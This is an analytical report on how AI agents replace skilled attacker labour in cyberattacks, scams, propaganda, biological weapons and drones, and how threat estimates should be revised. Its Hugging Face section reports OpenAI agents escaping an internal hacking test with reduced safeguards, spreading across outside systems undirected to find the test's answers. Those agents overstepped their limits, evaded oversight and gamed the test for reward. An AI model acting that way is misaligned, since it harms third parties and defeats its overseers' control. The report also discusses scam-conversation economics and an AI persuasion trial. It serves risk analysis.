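Murphy and Stone call companies that invest little in security and update slowly "trailing-edge organizations". Leading companies can adopt new defensive tools quickly, but trailing ones have to fit each tool to an unusual mixture of old systems, pay to keep it running and find someone to act on its warnings. They tend to spend more only after an attack. If many are attacked at once, they will compete for the same few security specialists, and repairs may take years. Much of the harm from a data leak falls on customers, so the company has less reason to hurry.

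Agents could ease the shortage of security specialists, just as they ease the shortage of attackers. A small company that can't hire a security team might pay for agents to read its alerts at night. It would still need someone to give those agents access, decide when they may shut down a system, and take the blame if they shut down the wrong one, whereas an attacker's agents don't need the victim's permission to act.

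### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The company was better able than most organisations to defend itself with AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected login details and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. A system that uses language models to sort security alerts helped reveal the attack.

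Hugging Face's security team had to work out what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first sent them to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model privately also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. By Hugging Face's account, the refusals affected the investigation, though news reports tend to describe GLM-5.2 as fighting off the attack.

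Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were responsible when it published its account on 16 July, and Fortune (2026) didn't name an attacker in its 20 July story. The next day, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, and were looking for the test's answers.

OpenAI first said the attack involved a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. In its fuller August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that an internal research model drove the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data. No person directed the research model or the Sol agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, dates the attack to August,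 but both companies' accounts place it in July. Researchers believe a separate group of OpenAI agents reached the other websites in Nolan's article.

The case complicates both objections. These agents didn't need to get paid and had no human attacker directing them, so two of the usual limits didn't apply. They found accounts and relays along the way, and OpenAI unintentionally supplied the computing power. The attack is therefore a poor model of crime, but it shows that an intrusion can happen without several of the inputs criminals need.

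Hugging Face used AI well in its defence and detected the attack within days, but the agents had already spread through its systems. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI was slower, despite having some of the world's best models. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the company didn't connect them to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. The leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July hadn't known how the agents were communicating. Better models wouldn't necessarily have fixed that, because the information was already inside the company.

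### The dispute over open-weight models

People now cite Hugging Face's experience in the dispute over whether governments should restrict open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that powerful open models create a risk of widespread and possibly devastating cyberattacks, and he is among those who say restrictions may be necessary. Others reply that open models help defenders more than attackers, and point to GLM-5.2.

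Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Providers could also solve the problem by approving trusted defenders, but only if they do so before the emergency. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the incident. Approval doesn't help a company that can't send its logs to an outside provider, and few small organisations have the computers or staff to run a large open-weight model. Small organisations would probably depend on a security firm for either option.

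Schneier thinks safeguards and reporting by AI companies could limit attacks for "a few months at best" before attackers pass around open models that have neither. This roughly fits UK AISI's estimate that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in mid-2026.

A lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models could help defenders a lot if they use it to fix flaws. If a closed model finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it at once, an organisation that installs the fix in 43 days, the median in Verizon's data for flaws under attack, would finish well before an open-weight model could find the same flaw. An organisation that takes five months, as Equifax did to deal with its forgotten application, could lose the whole advantage.

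## Scams, propaganda, biological weapons and armed drones

Computer intrusion suits AI agents because the target, the tools and most signs of success are on computers. Other attacks also take a lot of labour, but of different kinds. To judge whether AI could make those attacks more common, an analyst has to work out which labour is scarce, whether software can supply it, and what the attacker would still lack.

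### Scams and the cost of a reply

In one old email scam, a stranger offers the victim a share of a fortune but asks for money first. Many of these emails are hard to believe. Of those catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the fortune and 34% named another West African country, even though many people already associated Nigeria with this scam. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley explains why scammers might choose a story that most people laugh at.

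Sending the first email takes almost no time or money. Most of the work begins when people answer, because the scammer has to correspond with each of them at length, and many eventually realise it is a scam and drop out. A far-fetched first message discourages these people from answering at all, so those who do answer are the most likely to pay.

The earlier condition, G > c / p, applies to scam conversations as well as break-ins. If a victim pays $2,000 and a conversation takes $20 of somebody's time, answering every reply is profitable only if more than 1 in 100 leads to payment. If AI can hold the conversation for 5 cents, the threshold falls to 1 in 40,000. The table compares two invented emails at these costs.

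| First message | Replies | People who pay | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at 5 cents per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-fetched | 100 | 10 | $18,000 | $19,995 |
| Believable | 10,000 | 30 | Loss of $140,000 | $59,500 |

When people handle the replies, the believable email loses money because it attracts thousands of people who will never pay. When AI handles them, it earns three times as much as the far-fetched one. Scammers who use AI therefore have good reason to write more believable messages and to keep talking to sceptical people who were previously not worth the effort, so advice to watch for absurd stories will protect fewer people.

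Cheap replies also weaken a defence that Herley recommends, wasting scammers' time. Some hobbyists already do this by pretending to fall for scams. Such decoys make real victims rarer, and Herley calculates that making them ten times rarer could cut the number a scammer finds a thousandfold. But that assumes each wasted conversation is expensive. At 5 cents per conversation, 10,000 decoys would cost the scammer $500.

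However cheap the conversations become, scammers still need bank accounts and money mules.

### Romance fraud and forced labour

Long before AI, some criminal groups cut the cost of talking to scam targets by forcing people to do the work. In August 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that gangs were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams.

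In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied the romance frauds that many of these workers carry out. The researchers interviewed 5 fraud victims and 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them as trafficking victims, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

Workers first message strangers in bulk and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They then spend weeks or months posing as a friend or lover, with scripts to copy from. Once the victim trusts them, they hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment platform.

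In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. If AI did all of that work, the other 13%, or about 39 people, could deal with as many victims as the whole division does now. If all 300 staff did the remaining work, they could deal with nearly eight times as many. These figures are rough, because some of the 39 manage the other workers and would have less to do, but somebody would have to check the AI.

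All 34 scam compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, adjust their tone and draft replies. This is uplift, since a worker still handles each conversation. A minority described small trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported AI handling the whole trust-building stage, and insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

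That barrier may not last, because AI prices have fallen steeply since the interviews and police raids make it riskier to keep hundreds of people in one building. Replacing forced workers with software would reduce the demand for forced labor, but police would no longer have compounds to raid.

Gressel and colleagues also compared how well AI and people win trust. They told volunteers that they would text with two people every day for a week, but one partner was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, and on the seventh day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% (about 10) installed it when the AI asked and 18% (about 4) when the human asked. The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages.

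The comparison has several weaknesses besides its small sample. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, which no real target does. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps, so the volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. But a cheap AI can replace a scammer without outperforming one, and the test suggests that a model from early 2025 could already do so for at least a week of conversation.

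Automatic filters are unlikely to stop these conversations because the early stages look like ordinary friendship. Three widely used filters identified none of 250 simulated romance frauds.

Gangs are likely to rely on people longest for the last stage of a scam. Insiders consistently said that gangs give this stage to their most skilled staff, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. It also involves running the fake platform and laundering the money. If these specialists are already busy, AI that wins the trust of more victims will mostly let the specialists choose richer ones.

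### Propaganda

Online propaganda also takes a lot of writing. Before agents could do much hacking, Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much money language models could save a propagandist. Press reports on Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. From these he estimated that a post cost $0.44 on average, while a model could write one for about a cent.

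Musser expected most operators to have a person approve each post, at least with the models of 2023. Let w be the hourly wage and L the number of posts a person can write in an hour. A person can review posts α times as fast as writing them, a share p of the model's posts are usable, and each costs I to generate. Using the model is then cheaper when

**(w / (αL) + I) / p < w / L**

Because I is so small, this is roughly α > 1/p. When a person can review four posts in the time it takes to write one, the model saves money if more than a quarter of its posts are usable. Musser tried 10,000 combinations of wages, output and reviewing speed, and the average break-even point was also about a quarter.

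The table shows what a campaign of 10 million posts would cost at his average prices. The middle row gives the cost if reviewing is five times as fast as writing and half the model's posts are usable.

| How the posts get written | Cost per post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write them | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| AI writes them and people approve them | About $0.20 | About $2 million |
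| AI writes them and nobody checks | About $0.01 | About $100,000 |

About 90% of the cost in the middle row is the reviewer's time. Using a model to help the writers cuts the total cost by about half, while removing people altogether cuts it by 98%. Models have become far more reliable since 2023, so operators now have less reason to pay for a reviewer.

Musser also found that AI companies could make propaganda more expensive by closing operators' accounts, but not by much if an open model is nearly as good. If both models produce usable posts more than half the time and the open one is 90% as reliable as the private one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts. If monitoring added more than that, the operator would switch to the open model.

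All of this concerns only the cost of writing. Musser points out that maintaining fake accounts and finding ways to spread the posts can cost more. If writing makes up 30% of a campaign's budget, a 70% saving on writing cuts the total by only 21%.

In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after it began using a language model in 2023. With the model, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones, so the model had replaced writers without making the propaganda less effective.

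Persuasive articles still need readers. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters in June 2025 that the influence operations the company had caught using its models generally hadn't gained more engagement as a result. OpenAI has an interest in playing down the harm its products do, and it knows only about the operations it catches. But the finding is plausible, because propagandists are now limited mainly by readers' attention. Anyone can fill a website with articles, but the time people spend reading hasn't grown to match, so producing more text does little to attract readers.

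### Biological weapons

Scams and propaganda consist mostly of text, but making a biological weapon is largely physical work. Governments and suppliers restrict access to dangerous organisms, and the work requires people with different skills who can rely on one another.

Histories of past programmes suggest that money and scientific literature weren't enough to produce biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which covers state and terrorist programmes, emphasises know-how that people learn through practice and pass on by working together. This know-how was hard to convey in writing. Even the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, had to send experienced staff along with the documents when it moved work to a new site. Secrecy made the work harder because it kept scientists from helping each other solve problems. Shapiro's trade-off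 between secrecy and control applies here too.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and spent several years on biological weapons, but its attempts to spread disease in the 1990s killed nobody. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, a chemical weapon.

AI models now have much of the knowledge that can be written down. METR (2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI also helps novices a great deal in computer-based tests. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. In the study that produced those results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI did worse than the AI alone,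 much as people did in Tang and colleagues' hacking contest.

The latest controlled trial of hands-on work had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Participants received training only in safety and how to use AI.

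Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The result is consistent with AI having cut the success rate to a quarter or raised it 2.6-fold.

Partial progress gives a better idea of what AI contributed. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached at least that point. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements.

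Other results suggest a larger effect. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. It also mentions internal UK AISI studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Writing a plan is only part of the work, which may explain some of the gap between the planning result and Hong and colleagues' result.

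People disagree about why the trial turned out as it did. Some took the result as proof that text can't make up for a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks and found that wrong advice from the models accounted for part of the failure. Some participants went wrong at a planning step done entirely on a computer, before they needed any practical skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

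Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that people tend to treat very different skills as a single barrier. Students pick up basic laboratory technique in weeks, but learning to work out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed can take years. This matters for AI because diagnosing a failure is closer to what models do well than handling equipment is. But a model has only what a person notices and describes to work from, and a novice may not know what to look for.

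The trial provides little evidence about whether AI can replace people, because participants did all the physical work and AI only gave advice. Even a large effect would have been uplift, meaning that AI helped people do the work. For AI to replace the person in the laboratory, something else would have to do the physical work.

Robots can do some of the laboratory work, but so far only in narrow settings. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an AI system that planned and carried out selected chemical syntheses within a workflow designed by experts. Some automated laboratories connect their equipment well but can perform only a few physical actions, while others have dexterous robots that are hard to connect to an agent. AI models also don't yet have the expert judgement needed. The best model averaged below 50 out of 100 on *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests how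 well models design experiments in simulations of real laboratories. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could have ruled out the alternatives.

An attacker could also try to get other people to do the work without telling them its purpose. Rodriguez and colleagues, quoted by Turner (2026) in *November 2026 links*, conclude that if practical skill really is an insurmountable barrier, biosecurity experts should worry more about insiders and about AI agents misusing laboratories that run experiments for customers. Those laboratories would then supply the scarce skill, and they can check who is ordering what.

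### Armed drones

Most small attack drones in the war in Ukraine have had a human pilot. An army that wanted to fly 10,000 of them at once would need about 10,000 pilots, or fewer if each pilot could oversee several drones.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned for years about weapons that find and attack people without an operator. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, he argued that a few people could launch such weapons in enormous numbers, which would make them weapons of mass destruction. In the earlier formula, min(H × s, B / c), only the budget would then limit the size of the attack. A group with 100 pilots and $10 million could fly 100 drones at a time. If the drones cost $1,000 each and needed no pilots, the group could launch 10,000. Unlike nuclear weapons, such drones require no rare materials.

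Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, disagreed in a 2017 article for *IEEE Spectrum*. He was responding to *Slaughterbots*, a short film Russell helped make, in which terrorists use tiny drones for mass killing. Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce weapons for that purpose and then fail to keep them from terrorists. He also doubted that terrorists could organise an attack on that scale, or that defenders would be unable to counter it. Russell and three co-authors replied in the same magazine that existing defences couldn't protect ordinary people from large swarms.

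The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both views. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones in a year, so a state at war can clearly mass-produce them. A terrorist group would find it much harder to build even 10,000 in secret, and would also need explosives, storage and transport. Both armies rely heavily on Chinese parts, so suppliers have some power to limit production.

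Countermeasures raise the cost of each hit. If defenders stop 90% of drones that cost $1,000 each, a hit costs $10,000 on average. Nets and guns work whether or not a drone has a pilot, but some countermeasures depend on one. For example, one form of jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, so it wouldn't stop a drone that doesn't need the link.

Removing the pilot therefore does more than save labour, but the attacker still has to pay for each drone. A drone that hits a net is lost, whereas an AI agent that fails to break into one company can try another for a few dollars.

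### Where substitution goes furthest

The table compares these attacks with computer intrusion. Its fourth column shows how long an attacker must wait to learn whether an attempt worked.

| Kind of attack | Scarce labour | Can software supply it? | Wait for a result | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | Skilled operators | Much of it already | Seconds to hours | Ways to avoid detection and to profit |
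| Scams | People to hold conversations | Most of it, if the price is low enough | Minutes for a reply, weeks for a payment | Skilled closers and money laundering |
| Propaganda | Writers | Nearly all of it | Hours for clicks; changes of opinion may never show | Accounts and an audience |
| Biological weapons | Teams with practical skill and expert judgement | Some advice and planning | Often days or weeks | Materials and people to do physical work |
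| Armed drones | Pilots | Increasingly | Minutes, at the cost of a drone | Factories, parts, explosives and transport |

AI agents have gone furthest in substituting for skilled attackers where the work is digital and the attacker can quickly check the result, with exploit development the clearest example. The wait for a result matters because most attempts fail. If each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success, an agent needs 14 independent attempts for a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. That takes 14 minutes if each attempt takes a minute, but more than three months if each takes a week in a laboratory, where somebody also has to prepare every attempt.

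Propaganda is digital, but its effects are hard to measure. A model can write a million posts, but the operator can't easily tell which ones changed anyone's mind, so the model has little feedback to learn from. Scams give clearer feedback because the victim either pays or doesn't, although the result may take weeks. An AI system can run thousands of conversations at once, so the delay matters less than it would for a person running a few dozen.

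Legitimate scientific research follows a similar pattern. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Scientists have strong incentives to automate experiments and can buy the equipment openly. If they start automating experiments routinely, practical skill will become a weaker barrier to biological weapons too.

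## How threat estimates change

Computer intrusion is where agents have replaced the most skilled labour so far, so estimates of it need the most rebuilding. The usual calculation multiplies four numbers:

**expected annual harm = A × n × p × h**

Here A is the number of attackers, n is the number of operations each one runs in a year, p is the probability that an operation succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. An attacker can be one person or a gang. Harm is what victims lose, which can be far more than the attacker gains.

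Substitution most directly affects n, because a gang no longer needs a skilled person's time for every operation. It can also raise A, since people who could never have recruited a skilled partner can now attack. p could rise or fall, depending on whether the agents are better than the people they replace. For any given victim, h may hardly change, since a hospital that loses its records for a week suffers much the same harm whoever broke in. But the average h can fall as attackers move on to smaller victims, or rise if agents find more damaging secrets in stolen data.

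The four numbers also affect one another. Irregular expects growing numbers of alerts to overwhelm security teams that rely on people to sort them. A team that can investigate 50 alerts a day keeps up when 40 arrive but misses 90% of them when 500 arrive, so a rise in n can raise p. But companies that suffer more attacks may also spend more on defence, which would lower p.

### An invented estimate

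Suppose a country faces 50 gangs of ten people. Each gang runs 40 operations a year by hand, 20% of them succeed, and the average victim loses $500,000. That makes 2,000 operations, 400 successes and $200 million of harm a year.

Now suppose agents run the operations for $25 each, and every gang has $100,000 to spend. Each member can oversee 500 operations a year, so a gang has enough people to oversee 5,000, but its budget limits it to 4,000. The 50 gangs together run 200,000 operations, 100 times as many as before. If nothing else changed, the harm would also rise 100-fold, to $20 billion.

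But the gangs were already attacking the most attractive targets, so the extra operations go to poorer ones. This example assumes the success rate also falls, because gangs start with organisations where they know a way in. In practice, poorer organisations often have weaker defences, which would push the success rate up.

| Targets | Operations | Success rate | Harm per success | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
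| Richest, already under attack | 2,000 | 20% | $500,000 | $200 million |
| Middling | 18,000 | 8% | $100,000 | $144 million |
| Poorest | 180,000 | 4% | $20,000 | $144 million |
| All | 200,000 | 4.5% on average | $54,000 on average | $488 million |

With 100 times as many operations, total harm is 2.4 times as high, but the number of victims rises about 23-fold, from 400 to 9,040. A police force that has to respond to every victim would therefore see a much larger increase than a finance ministry that adds up losses.

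The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the $488 million.

| Change | Total harm | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate doubles for all targets | $976 million | 100% |
| Richest victims lose twice as much | $688 million | 41% |
| Twice as many gangs, with the extra operations all aimed at the poorest targets | $648 million | 33% |
| Success rate doubles for the poorest targets only | $632 million | 30% |
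| Price per operation halves | $528 million | 8% |

Halving the price of AI increases attacks by only 25% because the gangs don't have enough people to oversee more. Each gang could now afford 8,000 operations but can still oversee only 5,000, and the extra ones hit the poorest targets. An analyst who tracked only the price of AI would wrongly expect attacks to double.

The result depends even more on how quickly the targets get poorer. If the poorest group were as easy to attack and lost as much per victim as the middle group, total harm would be nearly $1.8 billion, about nine times the harm from manual attacks. Published cases are of little help here because few include both failed attempts and victims' losses.

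### Ordinary losses and disasters

An average describes small, frequent, unrelated losses well. If the 200,000 operations succeed or fail independently, the number of victims barely changes from year to year. For N operations with the same success rate, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is

**√(N × p × (1 − p))**

At the average success rate of 4.5%, that is about 93 victims, or 1% of the yearly total.

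Operations that rely on the same model or the same software flaw aren't independent, however. Let ρ be the correlation between any two operations, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. The standard deviation becomes

**√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))**

Even if ρ is only 0.001, this comes to about 1,320 victims, or 15% of the yearly total. The average is the same as before, but bad years are much worse.

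A disaster can also be a separate kind of event. Suppose that in one year out of 20, attackers' agents find a flaw in widely used software and break into 50,000 organisations before those organisations can install a fix. If each loses $50,000, that year costs an extra $2.5 billion. Spread over 20 years, this adds $125 million a year to the average, for a total of $613 million. But nineteen of those years cost about $488 million each, and the other costs about $3 billion. An insurer that kept $613 million in reserve would have too much in most years and far too little in the bad one. The chance of at least one such year in a decade is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

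AI could make it more common for many organisations to be open to the same attacks at the same time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a possible "discovery boom" in which models uncover flaws that have built up over years. If fixes arrive faster than organisations can install them, many will be left with the same unpatched flaws.

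Correlation can also help defenders, because closing one account or recognising one agent can stop many operations at once.

Analysts should estimate the risk of disaster as the chance that losses exceed a given amount, starting from specific scenarios such as a worm that its makers can't stop or an attack on a power grid. They can't learn much about either scenario from the number of ordinary break-ins.

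### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

Two published methods are meant to turn evidence about AI into threat estimates. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) look at the attacker's costs in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts collected from more than 20 countries.

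They used these records and other incident reports to choose seven common attack patterns: phishing, malware, denial of service (knocking a website offline with a flood of traffic), intercepting communications, zero-day attacks, SQL injection, and cross-site scripting. The last two are ways of feeding malicious input to websites.

For each pattern, the researchers identify the bottlenecks, the stages where attackers struggle most. In a zero-day attack, for example, the attacker has to find an unknown flaw, build a reliable exploit and use it before anyone releases a fix. The researchers consider how much time, labour and knowledge each stage takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They then assess how far AI could reduce these demands.

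They compare this to measuring inflation, where economists track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Here, analysts track how long each part of a fixed set of attack patterns takes. If an exploit that used to take an expert three weeks now takes an agent an afternoon, an analyst can see which attacks need that exploit.

To measure the changes, the team commissioned 50 new challenges that covered the bottlenecks. In early 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50, but none of the 12 hard ones. Those scores are now out of date, because each attempt allowed only 30 commands, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra has since worked on Zero Energy for 15 hours at a time.

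One finding by Rodriguez and colleagues has held up better. The model solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. Staying hidden matters most in a live network, and they concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to how AI could help attackers do it.

The method can account for attacks without human operators, because it counts labour and repetition among the costs. However, the test results show how often the model solved a challenge, but not how many hours of human work it would save or how many targets one person could attack at once.

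The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to look for bottlenecks where a model could meaningfully help attackers. An analyst who follows that advice literally would still picture a person carrying out the attack with a model's help.

### SaferAI's ransomware estimate

The other method produces an estimate in dollars. Murray, of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, and colleagues built nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the same four numbers as the formula above, and breaks down the probability of success by step of the attack.

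The first estimates were for a world without useful AI. Experts then estimated how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. The problems came from the Cybench hacking challenges and from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the work, reports that questioning human experts about one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. Nine experts therefore gave estimates for only that scenario, ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. For the other eight scenarios, a language model gave estimates while playing five different experts.

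For the ransomware scenario without AI, the calculation is

**10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

The estimate of 200 attempts a year is based mainly on staff time. Murray and colleagues assumed that half of all attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter run for ten days and may succeed. The average is a little over four days, which they rounded up to five. If six of a gang's ten members work on attacks, they could make six attempts a week. The researchers halved that to allow for delays and the difficulty of running so many at once, which gave about 150 a year. Other evidence suggested 350 to 400, so they settled on 200.

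Even before accounting for AI, they were much less sure about the number of gangs. Their low and high estimates were 1 and 40, which would change the total from $102 million to about $10 million or $410 million. The low and high estimates for attempts, 75 and 500, would give $38 million and $256 million.

The simulated experts expected AI to raise the number of attempts only slightly. Their most likely figure was about 215 a year with the AI of late 2025, and 250 with AI that could solve every problem in both tests. Across the nine scenarios, a rise in attempts per attacker was never the main cause of a change in harm. The simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back.

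Those limits are real, but 250 attempts a year is hard to reconcile with agents that do most of the work. If agents cut the human time per attempt from five days to half a day, SaferAI's staffing calculation would give about 1,500 attempts a year. With the other numbers unchanged, the harm would be about $770 million. That figure isn't a forecast, because the other numbers would probably change too, as the invented example shows. The model can account for agents replacing skilled attackers, but its figures are still based on a gang whose members carry out the attacks themselves.

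The model also has no budget limit, because Murray and colleagues judged that exploits, servers and other tools were too cheap to limit how many attacks a gang could run. That makes sense for a gang short of staff, but a gang that relies on agents may run out of money for tokens before it runs out of staff.

The models estimated more harm with late-2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Estimated harm fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, where the simulated experts judged that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. The researchers think the way the simulated experts stated their uncertainty also contributed to the fall.

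Based on the simulated experts' answers, the most likely annual harm in the small-company ransomware scenario was about $103 million with late-2025 AI, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that could solve every test problem, the most likely figure rose to $196 million. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may also be too low, since they rely on simulated experts alone.

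### Disputes over the dollar figures

SaferAI defends publishing such uncertain numbers by pointing to nuclear safety. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the numbers, and the commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such minor events. Because the commission had written down every assumption, critics also had something specific to correct.

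A reader of SaferAI's article doubted that this approach would work as well for hacking. He argued that the number of attacks rises sharply when an attack is very profitable, and that each further attack gains less as defenders respond and the easiest targets run out. Multiplying separate estimates misses both effects. He would rather ask experts directly to estimate total damage, so they can take everything into account.

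SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a single question about total damage doesn't show why they disagree. It accepts that its models treat the four numbers as independent and assume that defences never improve. It could add links between the numbers, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each link is.

The reader is right about the size of the problem. In the invented example, assuming that success rates and losses stay the same raises the estimate from $488 million to $20 billion. The narrow estimates are still useful, because an analyst who knows that agents have cut the hours per attempt can change that number and see how the estimate changes. SaferAI says it wants to try asking both kinds of question and investigating where the answers differ, which is a sensible compromise.

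Threat estimates that leave out better defences could be too high. But *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), warns that although AI strengthens both attackers and defenders, the costs may favour attackers.

Tests can stop measuring improvement when models get too good at them. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Claude Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but many of the tests first used to compare them were too easy to show the difference. SaferAI's scale stops at a model that solves every problem in Cybench and BountyBench, so any two models beyond that point would get the same estimate. SaferAI plans to add evidence from cyber ranges and real incidents, but it hasn't yet checked its estimates against actual attacks.

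### RAND's levels without the staff

Agents cause a different problem for RAND's operational capacity levels, which rank operations by the people and money behind them. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. The table shows what each level's labour would cost at that rate if an hour of agent work could replace an hour of skilled work. In the table, "several weeks" means four weeks, "several months" means three months and "years" means three years.

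| Level | Hours of skilled work | Cost of agents at $11 an hour | RAND's maximum budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC2 | 160 | $1,800 | $10,000 |
| OC3 | 4,800 | $53,000 | $1 million |
| OC4 | 200,000 | $2.2 million | $10 million |
| OC5 | 6 million | $66 million | $1 billion |

One person with $53,000 could then buy as much labour as an established criminal gang has. That person belongs at OC2 by headcount but at OC3 by labour and budget. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, the same labour would cost about $4,000, well within an individual hacker's budget.

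Assuming that an hour of agent work replaces an hour of skilled human work is generous to the agents, because nobody was defending Zero Energy. Agents also can't supply the state resources that attackers have at the top two levels. An attacker who uses agents may not fit a single level, so an analyst could separately record how much skilled work the attacker can deploy, how many people supervise it, how much money the attacker has, and what help they get from a state.

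RAND's scale can also set a threshold for agents acting alone. An agent that could run an OC3 operation by itself would do the work of ten experienced professionals over several months. It would need to hide in a well-defended network all that time, find its own servers and money, and recover if somebody shut part of it down. An agent with those abilities would be an attacker in its own right, and its operator might not be able to stop it.

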